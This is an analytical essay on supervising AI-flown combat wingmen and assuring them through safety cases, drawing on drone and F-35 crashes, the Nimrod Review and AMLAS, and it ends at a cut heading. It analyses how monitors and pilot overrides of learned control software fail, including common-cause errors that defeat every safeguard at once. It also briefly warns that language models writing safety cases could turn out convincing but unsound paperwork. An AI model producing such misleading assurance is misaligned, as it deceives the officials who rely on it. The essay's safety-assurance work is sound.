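In June 2018 the Watchkeeper drone WK050 landed too far along the runway and veered to the right, and its computer did not register the landing. Near the end of the runway the software aborted the landing, and the aircraft climbed away. At 40 feet the pilot cut the engine, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school. "Had no action been taken by the crew", the aircraft would have gone round by itself and could have tried to land again, according to the official report quoted in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree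 near Aberporth*. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request but withheld parts to protect the contractor's commercial interests and relations with allies, which makes it harder for other programmes to learn why the pilot cut the engine.

The five cases are limited as evidence about supervising an AI wingman. They are all accidents, so they show how supervision fails but not how often it succeeds. The crews were also mainly non-commissioned artillery soldiers, who are selected and trained differently from fighter pilots. But the recurring fault was that neither crews nor engineers knew what the automation would do in unusual conditions. More capable crews would not have fixed that, because the manuals did not contain the information.

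### When a surprise may be correct

A wingman whose software learned its tactics will do things that no manual describes. Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that pilots need a new way of thinking about this behavior. Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A, and found that the hardest part was becoming "something like a dog handler" at a single keystroke.

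In an ordinary aircraft, unexpected behaviour means a malfunction, so the pilot fixes it or stops. But an air force buys an AI agent because it can find solutions its operator did not think of, so some of its unexpected actions will be correct. Existing manuals cover how to approve or veto actions that follow from programmed rules, but not how to judge whether an agent's surprising action is a good solution or a malfunction. Search expects that operators under the stress of combat will reject whatever they do not understand, leaving the air force with what is in effect an expensive remote-controlled drone.

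Search proposes an "agent manual" for supervising agents, whichever aircraft they fly. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. An agent might easily stay inside a rectangular patrol area but struggle if one corner were missing. The manual would replace intuition with probabilities from simulation, adjusted for the quality of live sensor data. It would also account for the pilot's spare attention. A pilot chasing an enemy at full speed may manage one command in five minutes, so a task that needs more than that should count as higher risk. Search thinks one person could perhaps manage hundreds of drones on fixed patrols, but only one when landing it with a joystick.

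Search rejects three alternatives. Orders from senior leaders would take the judgement away from the people who fly. Telling crews to "expect the unexpected" is too vague to be useful. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general for this level of detail. Search has read the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for these aircraft, and none of the guidance so far teaches operators how to judge a surprise. Search now works at that command's headquarters, though the views in the article are personal.

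The case for stopping when the agent does something unexpected is also strong, and Search's flight supports it. On the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold a height and a speed inside an area on the map, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search overrode it and sent the jet to a heading that the team had planned beforehand to reduce the risk of a collision. The turn was a mistake, but nobody had time to work out whether there was a good reason for it before Search stepped in.

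Other pilots want fewer surprises. In UAS Vision's *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen*, Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, says that a human wingman earns trust by behaving in a "repeatable, consistent" way and by explaining their actions in the debrief. Jbeily wants pilots to fly with real drones as well as simulated ones, much as they fire a real missile in training to gain confidence in it. An AI agent can't reliably explain its actions, so pilots would have to learn how it behaves by watching it, and a software update could change that behavior.

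Much of the disagreement disappears once the costs are written down. If p is the chance that a surprising action is dangerous, stopping is the better choice when:

p × harm if the pilot does not stop > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

In a training rejoin, a needless break-off wastes a few minutes. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad, the pilot should stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in 10,000 (in practice, every time). In combat, with the wingman 20 miles away and drawing an enemy's attention, a needless stop could get the fighter pilot killed. If the harm risked by continuing is only 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the pilot should let the wingman continue unless the chance of danger is above about 5%. Nobody can estimate a probability in three seconds, so the squadron has to set rules beforehand, such as treating any surprise within a mile of a crewed aircraft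 as a reason to stop. Search's manual would be a good place for these rules, though its probabilities will be least reliable for rare failures, which may not appear in simulation.

Stopping an AI aircraft must also be safe. The WK050 pilot's intervention during an unexpected climb destroyed an aircraft that was recovering by itself. Search intervened with a planned heading, which kept the jet flying. An order to stop a wingman should therefore trigger one known manoeuvre, such as moving away to a set distance and holding there, and the pilot should have practised it until it requires no further decisions.

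### Cockpit, ground or larger aircraft

The supervisor need not be a fighter pilot. In CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024), Benjamin Jensen and three serving colonels worked through fictional air campaigns to compare where drones should be controlled from. They favour the cockpit for fighter sweeps and attacks on air defences, where the situation changes quickly, and a command centre, with its broader view, for strikes on supply lines and wide-area missile defence. For close support of troops, they suggest that soldiers on the ground could take control. They judge the options by what would help win and include no measurements of operators, but they warn that a pilot under stress and fear could receive more information than anyone can process.

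Putting the supervisor aboard a larger aircraft is a compromise. In a test by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, a battle manager aboard an aircraft used a touchscreen to direct AI-flown L-29 jets against two mock enemies, according to The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*. The test was the third of its type and the first in which a person oversaw the AI in real time. The sensors and weapons were simulated. In an Australian trial, the crew of an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft directed two wingmen in a similar way.

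For supervision, the three places compare like this:

| Controller | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | Knows where the fighter will turn next | Has the least attention to spare | Approving a rejoin, tactical orders in a fight |
| Crew of a larger aircraft | Can give one person the sole job of watching wingmen | Is an attractive target, and may be far from the formation | Patrols and groups of several wingmen |
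| Ground operator | Can change shifts and call an engineer | Depends entirely on long-distance links that an enemy can jam | Take-off, landing and transit |

Signal delay matters less than the time a person takes to notice danger. Sending a message through a geostationary satellite and getting a reply takes about half a second. At 50 feet per second, a wingman covers 25 feet in that time, compared with 150 to 300 feet while somebody notices the danger. A dedicated operator on the ground may well notice it enough sooner than a pilot in a fight to make up for the delay. The more serious risk is that the link fails, leaving the operator unable to intervene.

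A ground operator, however, doesn't know that the fighter pilot is about to turn hard left to avoid a missile. No operator is well placed to supervise the ten-second rejoin, so the wingman has to be able to finish or abandon its approach safely without supervision. For the rest of the sortie, the best arrangement is probably for the ground operator to control the wingman during departure and return, and for the fighter pilot or radar crew to take over in between.

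A fault can be overlooked at each transfer, as the two codes were when a technician read them out to the WK043 crew. The panel found that nobody had taken responsibility for the decision to continue. Whoever hands over a wingman should state its open faults and its current order, and the new controller should accept each one aloud or refuse the aircraft. A fighter pilot who is too busy for that conversation is also too busy to supervise the wingman, and should leave it with the controller who has time.

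## Joining the three sets of evidence into one safety case

The designers' tests, the maintainers' records and the pilot trials each cover part of a rejoin, and the official who signs the approval needs to know whether the parts fit together. British military aircraft must have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205*, a simple risk assessment is not enough for a complex aircraft, because it misses risks that add up or affect each other.

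For airliners, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. This works because airline flying is stable and well understood. Military tasks and surroundings change much more, so Britain makes one senior officer responsible for a single safety argument. American rules generally require only a compliance report and a list of accepted risks, so an American wingman programme would write an argument joining the three sets of evidence only by choice.

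### From claim to evidence

The argument starts with a claim narrow enough to test. For example, the claim might be that one wingman can join one F-22 in daylight, within stated speeds and turn rates, with less than one collision per million flight hours. The team splits this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

The Military Aviation Authority suggests two main branches for a safety case, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. Its worked example follows the second branch down to aircrew competence, which depends on training, recent practice and regular assessment. Logbooks are evidence of recent practice, but there must also be evidence that supervisors check them every month, because unchecked logbooks may be wrong. The same applies to a wingman's loading records.

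An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it at that point. In the British example, the claim that flying orders deal with the hazards relies on all the credible hazards having been identified. This is marked as an assumption in the argument, and another part of the safety case has to justify it.

If the owner sends departments to collect evidence before the argument exists, each will tend to submit the documents it already has and report that its own area is fit. The Military Aviation Authority warns that this produces the best argument the available evidence allows, which may not be enough to support the claim. The wingman programmes are at risk of this because the Air Force ordered the airframes before choosing the mission software.

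### AMLAS, a method for the learned part

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of the argument that covers a learned function. Their University of York method has six stages. For the rejoin network, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole aircraft and decides which ones the network must help to meet, such as keeping a minimum distance from the fighter.
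2. **Requirements.** It turns these into something testable, for example closing at less than 10 feet per second between 300 and 100 feet. In the York example, a car's duty to identify pedestrians becomes a limit on how far the box it draws may exceed the person's outline.
3. **Data.** It specifies which situations training and testing must cover, and checks that they do.
4. **Learning.** It trains the network and records why it chose this model over others.
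5. **Verification.** It checks the finished network against the requirements, using cases that the developers did not train on.
6. **Deployment.** It puts the network on the aircraft's computer and tests the two together.

Each stage produces a result and part of the argument. A failure at stage 5 may send the team back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. The Military Aviation Authority lists the method among the guidance applicants can use.

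AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, but developers often train combat software by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to this training and demonstrates it on a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. This is a reasonable starting point, but avoiding one obstacle is much simpler than joining another jet that may turn.

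The most important assumption, made at stage 1, is that the network has received the right safety requirements. The whole argument depends on this, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the complete system. York's later eight-stage SACE guidance covers the system and its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

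Hawkins and colleagues also let the team set a looser requirement for the network if a conventional monitor or a person backs it up, provided the team allows for human weaknesses such as trusting automation too much. Suppose the monitor misses one unsafe approach in 1,000, and the team expects the pilot to catch nine in ten of those. To stay within one collision per million hours, the network may then command an unsafe approach once every 100 hours. If trials later show that pilots never react in time, the requirement was wrong, and a network that just meets it would cause ten collisions per million hours even if its developers completed all six stages perfectly.

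### What the aircraft analysis assumes about everyone else

The rejoin hazard list includes errors by ground crews and pilots that aircraft engineers cannot rule out on their own. In a joint safety case, the engineers write down the assumptions they are relying on, and each one gets an owner.

| The aircraft analysis assumes | Who must prove it | What happens if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| The jet carries the software that the testers flew | Maintainers, by reading the files back from the jet | The flight-test results no longer apply to this jet |
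| Its navigation data and clock are right | The ground operator and maintainers, with an independent check | The network and the monitor both place the fighter wrongly |
| The recorded weight matches the fuel and weapons aboard | The loaders | The wingman needs more room to turn away than the monitor allows |
| The minimum distance in the mission plan matches the pilot's briefing | The ground operator and a second person holding the briefing | The monitor protects the wrong distance |
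| The pilot notices a bad approach and breaks it off in time | The human factors team, using surprise failures under a realistic workload | The pilot no longer counts as a safeguard, and the risk rises by one level |
| The pilot knows which way this version breaks off | The training staff | The pilot may turn into the wingman's path |
| The fighter turns no harder than a stated limit | The squadron, through its orders and recorded flight data | The monitor may start its escape too late |

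Maintainers need a number from the engineers before they can complete some of these proofs. They can't show that a clock is right, for example, without knowing how accurate it has to be. At 400 knots, an error of a hundredth of a second shifts the fighter's estimated position by about 7 feet. If the engineers can tolerate no more than that, the maintenance manual has to require the clock to be accurate to a hundredth of a second, and the test equipment on a remote airstrip has to be able to measure an error that small.

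The proof that the pilot can react in time fails for a fast approach, because the pilot needs 11 seconds and has 10. The team can still allow the rejoin if the monitor is good enough by itself, or if the wingman approaches more slowly. It can't keep relying on the pilot in a fast approach just because the other evidence looks strong.

The squadron's promise about turning may be the hardest to keep. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the wingman was responsible for avoiding the lead, and the lead was responsible for flying a planned manoeuvre predictably. But a fighter pilot evading a missile will turn as hard as necessary. The claim therefore has to exclude rejoins under attack, or the engineers have to show that the wingman can avoid an F-22 making its hardest possible turn.

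The pilot trials also rest on the assumption that the wingman in service behaves like the one in the simulator, which depends on the maintainers. The maintainers assume that a jet that passes every check on their list is fit for close formation, which depends on the engineers having listed the right checks.

### When one mistake defeats two safeguards

Suppose the network commands an unsafe approach once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every missed command ends in a collision. If the two fail independently, there will be one collision per million hours:

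0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour

Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also disables the monitor. For example, a ground operator might load wrong navigation data, so that both programs place the fighter 300 feet from its true position. The monitor then misses all of that 1%, as well as one in 1,000 of the rest:

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011 per hour

That is about 11 collisions per million hours, compared with one in the first estimate. On the Air Force's risk matrix, a catastrophic mishap rate of one per million hours is on the line between medium and serious risk, while 11 per million is high. One assumption about navigation data therefore determines whether a programme manager may be able to accept the risk or the service's most senior acquisition official has to. For 150 wingmen flying 200 hours a year each, the rate rises from one collision every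 33 years to one every three years.

A better monitor barely helps:

| Unsafe commands that share a cause with the monitor's failure | Collisions per million hours if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 | If it misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

With a shared fraction of 1%, making the monitor ten times better would reduce the collision rate by less than a tenth. A ground check that caught nine in ten of the shared errors would cut the rate from 11 to about 2. The aircraft's designers may never propose that check, because it isn't part of the aircraft.

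The pilot may share the error as well. If the cockpit display uses the same navigation data to show the wingman's position, it will show a normal approach, and the pilot will see the problem only by looking out of the window. A single error in that data can therefore defeat all three safeguards.

Measuring the shared fraction would take years. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300 unsafe commands, all caught by the monitor, to show that the fraction is below 1%. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours, or ten years for a fleet of 150 aircraft.

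The evidence has to come mainly from tracing every input back to its source and removing any shared sources. For instance, a wingman could use its own radar to measure its distance from the fighter and check the position that the data link reports. Engineers can also deliberately load wrong data in a simulator to see whether the monitor handles it, but only for errors they have thought of.

In Have Raider, an earlier Air Force project that tested a conventional rejoin controller, a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot provided the protection. A wingman team could also fly its monitor this way on a crewed test aircraft and investigate every case in which the pilot intervened but the monitor would not have.

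### The F-35 at Eielson

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A crashed during a training flight from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The jet's automation was conventional, with no learned functions. In a report the Air Force released on 26 August, the accident board found that water in the hydraulic fluid had frozen and caused the landing gear to malfunction, according to The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025).

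The temperature was about −1°F. After take-off the nose gear did not retract fully, and when the pilot lowered it again, the wheel jammed at an angle. Investigators later found that about a third of the fluid they recovered from the nose gear and the right main gear was water.

The pilot worked through the checklists and then joined a conference call with five Lockheed Martin engineers, including specialists in software, flight safety and landing gear. The call lasted about 50 minutes while the jet circled near the base. The pilot tried two touch-and-go landings, briefly putting the wheels on the runway to knock the nose wheel straight. Neither straightened it, and ice now kept the main landing gear from extending fully.

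An F-35 has sensors on its landing gear that detect whether its wheels are carrying weight. Ice kept the gear partly compressed, so the sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground. After the second attempt, the software switched to the control rules it uses on the ground, and the jet became uncontrollable in the air. The pilot ejected and survived, but the aircraft, worth nearly $200 million, was destroyed.

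Each group could have had respectable evidence for its own part:

| Evidence | Why it could look sound | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | The jet needs different control rules on the ground, and several sensors guard against one false reading | Ice from contaminated fluid can affect more than one sensor |
| Maintenance | Records can show that crews serviced the gear on time and to the right pressure | Such records do not show how much water is in the fluid |
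| Cockpit | The pilot followed the checklists and consulted the manufacturer's specialists | Advice for a jammed wheel could trigger a change in the flight controls |

The board criticised the oversight of hazardous materials at Eielson and found that maintenance crews had not followed the procedures for servicing the hydraulics. It also listed decisions made during the flight, including those on the call, among the causes. But the design would have been vulnerable to ice in the landing gear whatever its cause, and even perfect servicing records would not have revealed the contamination unless somebody had sampled the fluid.

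Lockheed Martin already knew about part of the problem and had warned in an April 2024 maintenance newsletter that the sensors could malfunction in extreme cold and make the aircraft hard to control. The board concluded that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. As with the A400M whose engines lost their data at Seville, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

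A good safety case would have listed "the landing gear extends fully in flight" as an assumption behind the ground-mode software and made the maintainers responsible for proving it in cold weather. When the pilot reported frozen gear, someone on the call could then have looked up which other functions depended on that assumption. This is easier to see after the crash, and it would have worked only if whoever wrote the safety case had considered ice.

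### The charge from the Nimrod Review

The safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that burned over Afghanistan in 2006 failed in this way. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found it at least as likely as not that every part had worked as designed. Fuel had probably overflowed through a valve during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and met a hot-air duct.

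The safety case was complete by 2005, and the Military Aviation Authority sets out its errors. They came from all three of the areas that a wingman's case has to join:

- The aircraft as built: it credited the area where the fire started with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist.
- The aircraft in use: it stated that crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines, although they used it routinely throughout flights.
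- The aircraft as maintained: it relied on insulation around the duct that had gaps and was in poor condition. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, when by 2006 the operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight.

The one-in-a-million figure implied that a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have one leak a century. Any mechanic who worked on the aircraft could have corrected that estimate. But staff at the Nimrod's home base did not know that the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

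Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing its safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. The contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, yet the independent reviewers did not stop the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases in general had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

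Other critics doubt the value of safety cases altogether. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed their use across industries and cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators do their job. One of those studies was by Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook. Wilkinson, a risk consultant, replies that experienced practitioners already understand the problems Leveson raises, and that mature regimes such as Britain's have mostly dealt with them.

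The regulator's experience with military aircraft weakens that reply. Some years after the Nimrod Review, the Military Aviation Authority found that many safety cases were still stores of evidence with no argument connecting them, and that people often did not understand how to build one. The critics are right that no measurements have shown that safety cases prevent accidents. But a safety case requires people to write down the assumptions about ice or fuel leaks, which would exist with or without it.

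### Challenge, doubt and updating

The British government accepted 80 of the 84 Nimrod recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement in December 2009. Three remedies matter for a wingman.

Someone outside the programme has to look for flaws in the safety argument. Since a 2022 rule change by the Military Aviation Authority, a safety case needs independent assurance before the aircraft enters service and every year after that. These reviews are useful only if the reviewers challenge the content of the safety case. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors tended to examine the process, and independent reviewers had seen the Nimrod safety case. For the rejoin, a reviewer could trace one assumption, such as the one about the clock, from the test equipment in the hangar to the monitor's code.

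*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports that researchers have also begun using language models to write safety cases and to search for reasons why an argument might fail. The search is the more promising use, because a model can quickly list a hundred possible objections and an engineer can discard the poor ones. A model that writes the case itself could produce convincing but unsound paperwork, as the Nimrod's contractors did, and produce it faster.

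Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of arguing that a product is safe. He also put this proposal to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Military Aviation Authority recommends that safety cases involving AI state the uncertainty in any risk figure. In the rejoin argument, "11 collisions per million hours" should therefore appear with the range of shared fractions that the team cannot rule out. If that range is 0.1% to 5%, the rate could be anywhere from 2 to 51 collisions per million hours.

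*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) goes further. It links the claims in an automated parking system's safety case to evidence from operation and calculates a confidence value for them. This value helps to show which claim is weakest, but it doesn't protect against an assumption that nobody included, so a high score for the whole case would mean little. In *Safety Cases*, Habli (2020) asks how to judge the evidence for safety cases themselves.

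The Military Aviation Authority also advises applicants to keep watching for counter-evidence in service. This is easy to do for the rejoin argument, because it contains figures that can be checked against fleet data. If the network commands an unsafe approach once in 1,000 hours, 150 wingmen flying 200 hours each should trigger the monitor about 30 times a year. Chance might raise the count to 40, but if it reaches 60, the assumed rate is almost certainly wrong, and the owner should suspend close rejoins until someone knows why. Every fuel leak on the Nimrod gave engineers a comparable warning, but nobody had connected the leak records to the safety claim.

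A safety case that changes every week is hard for an independent reviewer to challenge, and one that fills several thousand pages will not help a squadron commander. Haddon-Cave's principles included keeping the case succinct, accessible and light on documents, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. A squadron could keep the assumptions table on a single sheet beside the release forms and store the supporting evidence elsewhere.

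### When the evidence conflicts

The official who accepts the remaining risk, a duty holder in Britain or a risk acceptance authority in the United States, is likely to receive reports that support different conclusions.

Suppose the flight-test team reports 500 rejoins without a problem, and an audit of the hangar finds wrong navigation data in one load out of 200. The 500 successes do not outweigh the audit finding, because the test team could easily have a clean record even if the danger is real. If one wrong load in ten would lead to a near collision, there would be one near collision in every 2,000 rejoins on average, and the team would have had about a 78% chance of seeing none in 500. With 15,000 rejoins a year, the fleet would have seven or eight near collisions annually.

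The official should therefore ask how likely each team would have been to find the problem if it existed. A report that would have looked the same with or without the problem provides almost no evidence, however many flights it covers. Averaging the three areas, or rating each green, yellow or red and counting the greens, hides this weakness. A claim that depends on the data, the monitor and the pilot all working is false if any one of them fails.

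Sometimes two reports conflict but are both right, because they describe different conditions. For example, thirteen pilots may all break off a bad approach in time in a simulator trial, although a timing calculation shows that they can't. The simulated wingman may have closed at 10 feet per second from 500 feet, which gave the pilots 50 seconds, while the calculation assumed 50 feet per second, which gives them 10 seconds. The safety claim then has to state a maximum closing speed, and the monitor has to enforce it.

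If the conflict remains, the official can delay, order a redesign, or approve a narrower claim that all the evidence supports. For the rejoin, the official might let the wingman approach to 2,000 feet and hold there, with no close formation until the ground unit has an independent check on navigation data. This keeps the aircraft flying and gathering evidence but limits what the squadron can do. A commander preparing for war may reasonably accept more risk for more capability. In that case, the official should openly sign for the higher risk figure. The record should include the evidence against the decision and the findings that would reverse it, so that the next official can recognise them.

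## Approving changes after the aircraft enters service

The official who signs for the rejoin approves one configuration of the wingman for stated tasks in stated conditions. All three can change within months. A supplier may correct a fault in the mission software or retrain a network on new data, a squadron may invent a tactic that the pilot trials never covered, and the Air Force may replace the supplier.

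Operating conditions can change even when the aircraft's software stays the same, which engineers call drift. Suppose the training data came from dry desert air, and the squadron moves to the humid western Pacific, where an infrared sensor picks up a fighter at shorter range. Every file on the jet still matches the approved version, but the evidence used to approve it applies less well to the new conditions.

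American rules handle deliberate changes much better than drift. Under the 2022 edition of the airworthiness instruction, which the Department of the Air Force (2024) amended by memorandum, engineers had to assess every change to an aircraft's configuration, usage, operating envelope or service life. Commands also had to warn the programme manager of planned changes in how they used the aircraft. Neither requirement applies to drift, because it is unplanned.

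### How the Air Force classifies a change

The current edition of that instruction, DAFI 62-601, dates from 30 June 2025. It covers design, production, operation and maintenance, according to AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition site. *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024), a U.S. Air Force bulletin, gives the detailed steps for judging a change. The bulletin predates that edition, but Dayton Aerospace still listed both as current in February 2026.

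The bulletin covers permanent and temporary changes to hardware, software, technical manuals and mission usage. The steps run roughly like this:

1. Engineers decide whether the change affects airworthiness, using the subsections of MIL-HDBK-516 as a checklist. It does if it needs proof against even one criterion outside the sections on systems engineering and system safety, whether or not that proof already exists.
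2. They identify the credible hazards in each affected subsection and rate the risk. They can't take credit for tests that they have yet to do.
3. If the worst risk is serious or high, the change is "reportable", which generally takes the decision above the engineers to whom the airworthiness authority has delegated approvals. Those engineers may treat a minor change as reportable, but may not do the reverse.
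4. Every change that affects airworthiness then gets its own assessment, and the criteria from the first step determine what the team must test again.

Retraining a rejoin network would almost always be reportable, because nobody can show on the first day that the retrained network will cause less than one collision per million flight hours.

It is harder to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. The bulletin lets engineers reuse data that a recognised authority has already approved, such as results from environmental tests on equipment from another aircraft. They can therefore reuse the vibration test results for the wingman's computer after retraining its network. Reusing the rejoin trial results is more difficult to justify, because retraining can change every weight in the network.

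The chief engineer needs approval for the first judgement before the Air Force awards the contract for the change, but if a contract covers a year of software updates, nobody knows when it is signed what the later updates will contain. One remedy would be to agree on classes of change in advance, each with its own tests and limits. The US Food and Drug Administration can already approve plans of this kind for medical devices under a law passed in 2022.

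Changes to aircraft at the test centre can be approved faster. The Air Force Test Center (2025) let its chief engineers sign flight releases for temporary modifications that met every handbook criterion. Temporary modifications that didn't meet every criterion went one level up for approval. The chief engineers' permission was due to lapse after a year unless the centre wrote it into its permanent rules.

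### What a common interface isolates

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy to aircraft. It should keep any single firm from locking the Air Force into its product. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that Collins software has flown on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44. It concludes that mission software can be "decoupled from specific vehicle hardware", and Helfrich wants to send the best algorithms quickly to any compliant aircraft.

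It is tempting to infer that a new supplier's software needs little retesting. That is true of some things and false of others:

| What may differ between suppliers | Does the interface contain it? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Format and units of messages | Yes | An automated check of each message type |
| Timing of messages | Yes, where the standard sets deadlines | The new software on the aircraft's computer at its busiest |
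| Stability, take-off and landing | Mostly, if the flight autonomy rejects unsafe orders | Rapid or reversing orders that the old software never sent |
| Manoeuvre habits | No | Rejoins, break-offs and the monitor's assumptions |
| Demands on the pilot | No | Trials with surprise failures |
| Loading and turnaround | No | The loading procedure, the list of approved files and practice releases |

Each wingman may prompt the pilot for a decision every two minutes with one supplier's software and every 30 seconds with another's. Switching from the first to the second would take a pilot with four wingmen from two requests a minute to eight, even though every message is valid.

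The flights are good evidence that the connection works, but they provide little evidence about retesting because they didn't compare predictions from one airframe with results from another. A better trial would be to move a supplier's tested software to the other aircraft, predict the result of each test point and count the wrong predictions. Even if all 60 of 60 predictions were right, up to 5% of points could still behave differently. That result might justify dropping many tests of messages and stability, but not the rejoins.

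### A retrained model that turns tighter

Suppose a supplier retrains its mission autonomy, and the new model wins more simulated fights because it turns at 6 g instead of 5 g. It uses the same interface, and it breaks no limit because engineers cleared the airframe for 7 g.

The wing still wears out faster. The bending load in a turn is roughly proportional to g, and fatigue damage rises much faster than the load. If damage grows with the fourth power of the load (an illustrative figure, since the real one depends on the metal and the part), each turn does about twice as much:

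(6 / 5)⁴ ≈ 2.1

If turns used to cause 60% of the fatigue in a wing fitting, the total rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.1, or about 1.64 times the old rate. The effects spread from there:

| Item | Old model, 5 g | New model, 6 g | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe life of the fitting | 4,000 hours | About 2,400 hours | Structural engineers |
| Inspection interval | 500 hours | About 300 hours | Maintenance planners |
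| Sideways movement in two seconds | 315 ft | 380 ft | The monitor's designers |
| Time for a 90-degree turn at 400 knots | 6.7 seconds | 5.6 seconds | Squadron instructors |

At 200 hours a year, the fitting lasts 12 years instead of 20. If the inspection interval stays at 500 hours, a crack could grow to a dangerous size between two inspections, even when maintainers carry out both perfectly.

The monitor's distances may be wrong too. If its designers allowed two seconds to detect and reverse a bad turn, and assumed turns of at most 5 g, the wingman can end up about 65 ft closer to the fighter than they planned. If the monitor caps turns at 5.5 g, it will instead interrupt every hard turn, and the supplier will want a higher cap. Raising the cap would be a separate change to the monitor, which the safety argument relies on most.

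Pilots have to relearn where to look. By the time the old model would have finished a 90-degree turn, the new one is about 570 ft from where the old one would be. A pilot used to the old model could turn into the new one's path.

The structural rules may not cover a retrained model that increases fatigue. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Structural Integrity Program and Aerospace Equipment Structural Management* (2025), a programme must revise its structural plan and have a senior acquisition official approve it before the service modifies an aircraft or begins regular flights on a new mission. Retraining a model arguably does not trigger this requirement, because the airframe and the nominal mission stay the same. The programme should therefore set its own trigger for revising the plan, such as any predicted rise of more than 10% in fatigue per flight hour.

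Usage data provide a safeguard if the approval process misses a problem. Combat units must submit load records for each aircraft, including uncrewed ones, by the end of the next duty day, and must explain any quarter in which they submit less than 90%. Air Combat Command's sample form shows only 72 of 225 downloads, and the reasons listed for the shortfall include a corrupt hard drive. Those figures are only an example, but a unit operating from a remote airstrip could easily have a similar shortfall.

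### Choosing the regression tests

Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Repeating every test after each update would take months, so the team needs a rule for choosing which to repeat. A workable rule is to retest every claim in the safety case whose evidence the update could change.

A simulator can find most of those claims. The team runs the old and new models on the same 100,000 rejoins, some from real flights, and flags each case where the closest distance changes by more than 25 ft or the peak load by more than 0.2 g. Suppose it flags 4,000 cases. In 3,900 of them the fighter turns hard, which is where the supplier meant the model to change. The other 100 are straight approaches, and they deserve the most attention because the model should have behaved as before.

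The team would then fly:

- the flagged cases that came closest to a limit, from both groups
- every past failure or near miss, whether or not the simulator flagged it
- a short fixed set of ordinary rejoins, so that results stay comparable across versions
- a few cases picked at random from the 96,000 that looked unchanged, to check the simulator

If the supplier can't explain the 100 straight approaches, the team should treat the update as a new model and repeat the full programme. This rule depends on the simulator, which can't reveal differences caused by anything it leaves out, such as a late data report. The random cases are included to help find those differences, but a handful of them would miss a rare error.

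### Watching the fleet

For every sortie, a monitoring programme needs to record the software version, the network's inputs and commands, each monitor intervention with the margin at the time, each pilot override, the loads, and any gaps in the data link. Without the inputs, engineers could see that a wingman turned the wrong way but not what it was responding to.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes two kinds of drift to monitor. Data drift occurs when the inputs stop resembling the training data, and concept drift occurs when the right response to the same inputs changes, for instance because an enemy has learned to exploit the old response. The study found that practical guidance for the years in service remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. Its own framework is conceptual, so it offers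 no evidence that monitoring for drift would catch a failure in time.

Data drift is easier to measure. If the fighter turned harder than 3 g in 2% of the training rejoins but in 12 of the squadron's last 100, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. That is a reason to run more tests at high g and to restrict those rejoins in the meantime, though the network may be performing well in them. Checking one quantity at a time will miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.

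Some events should suspend close rejoins at once:

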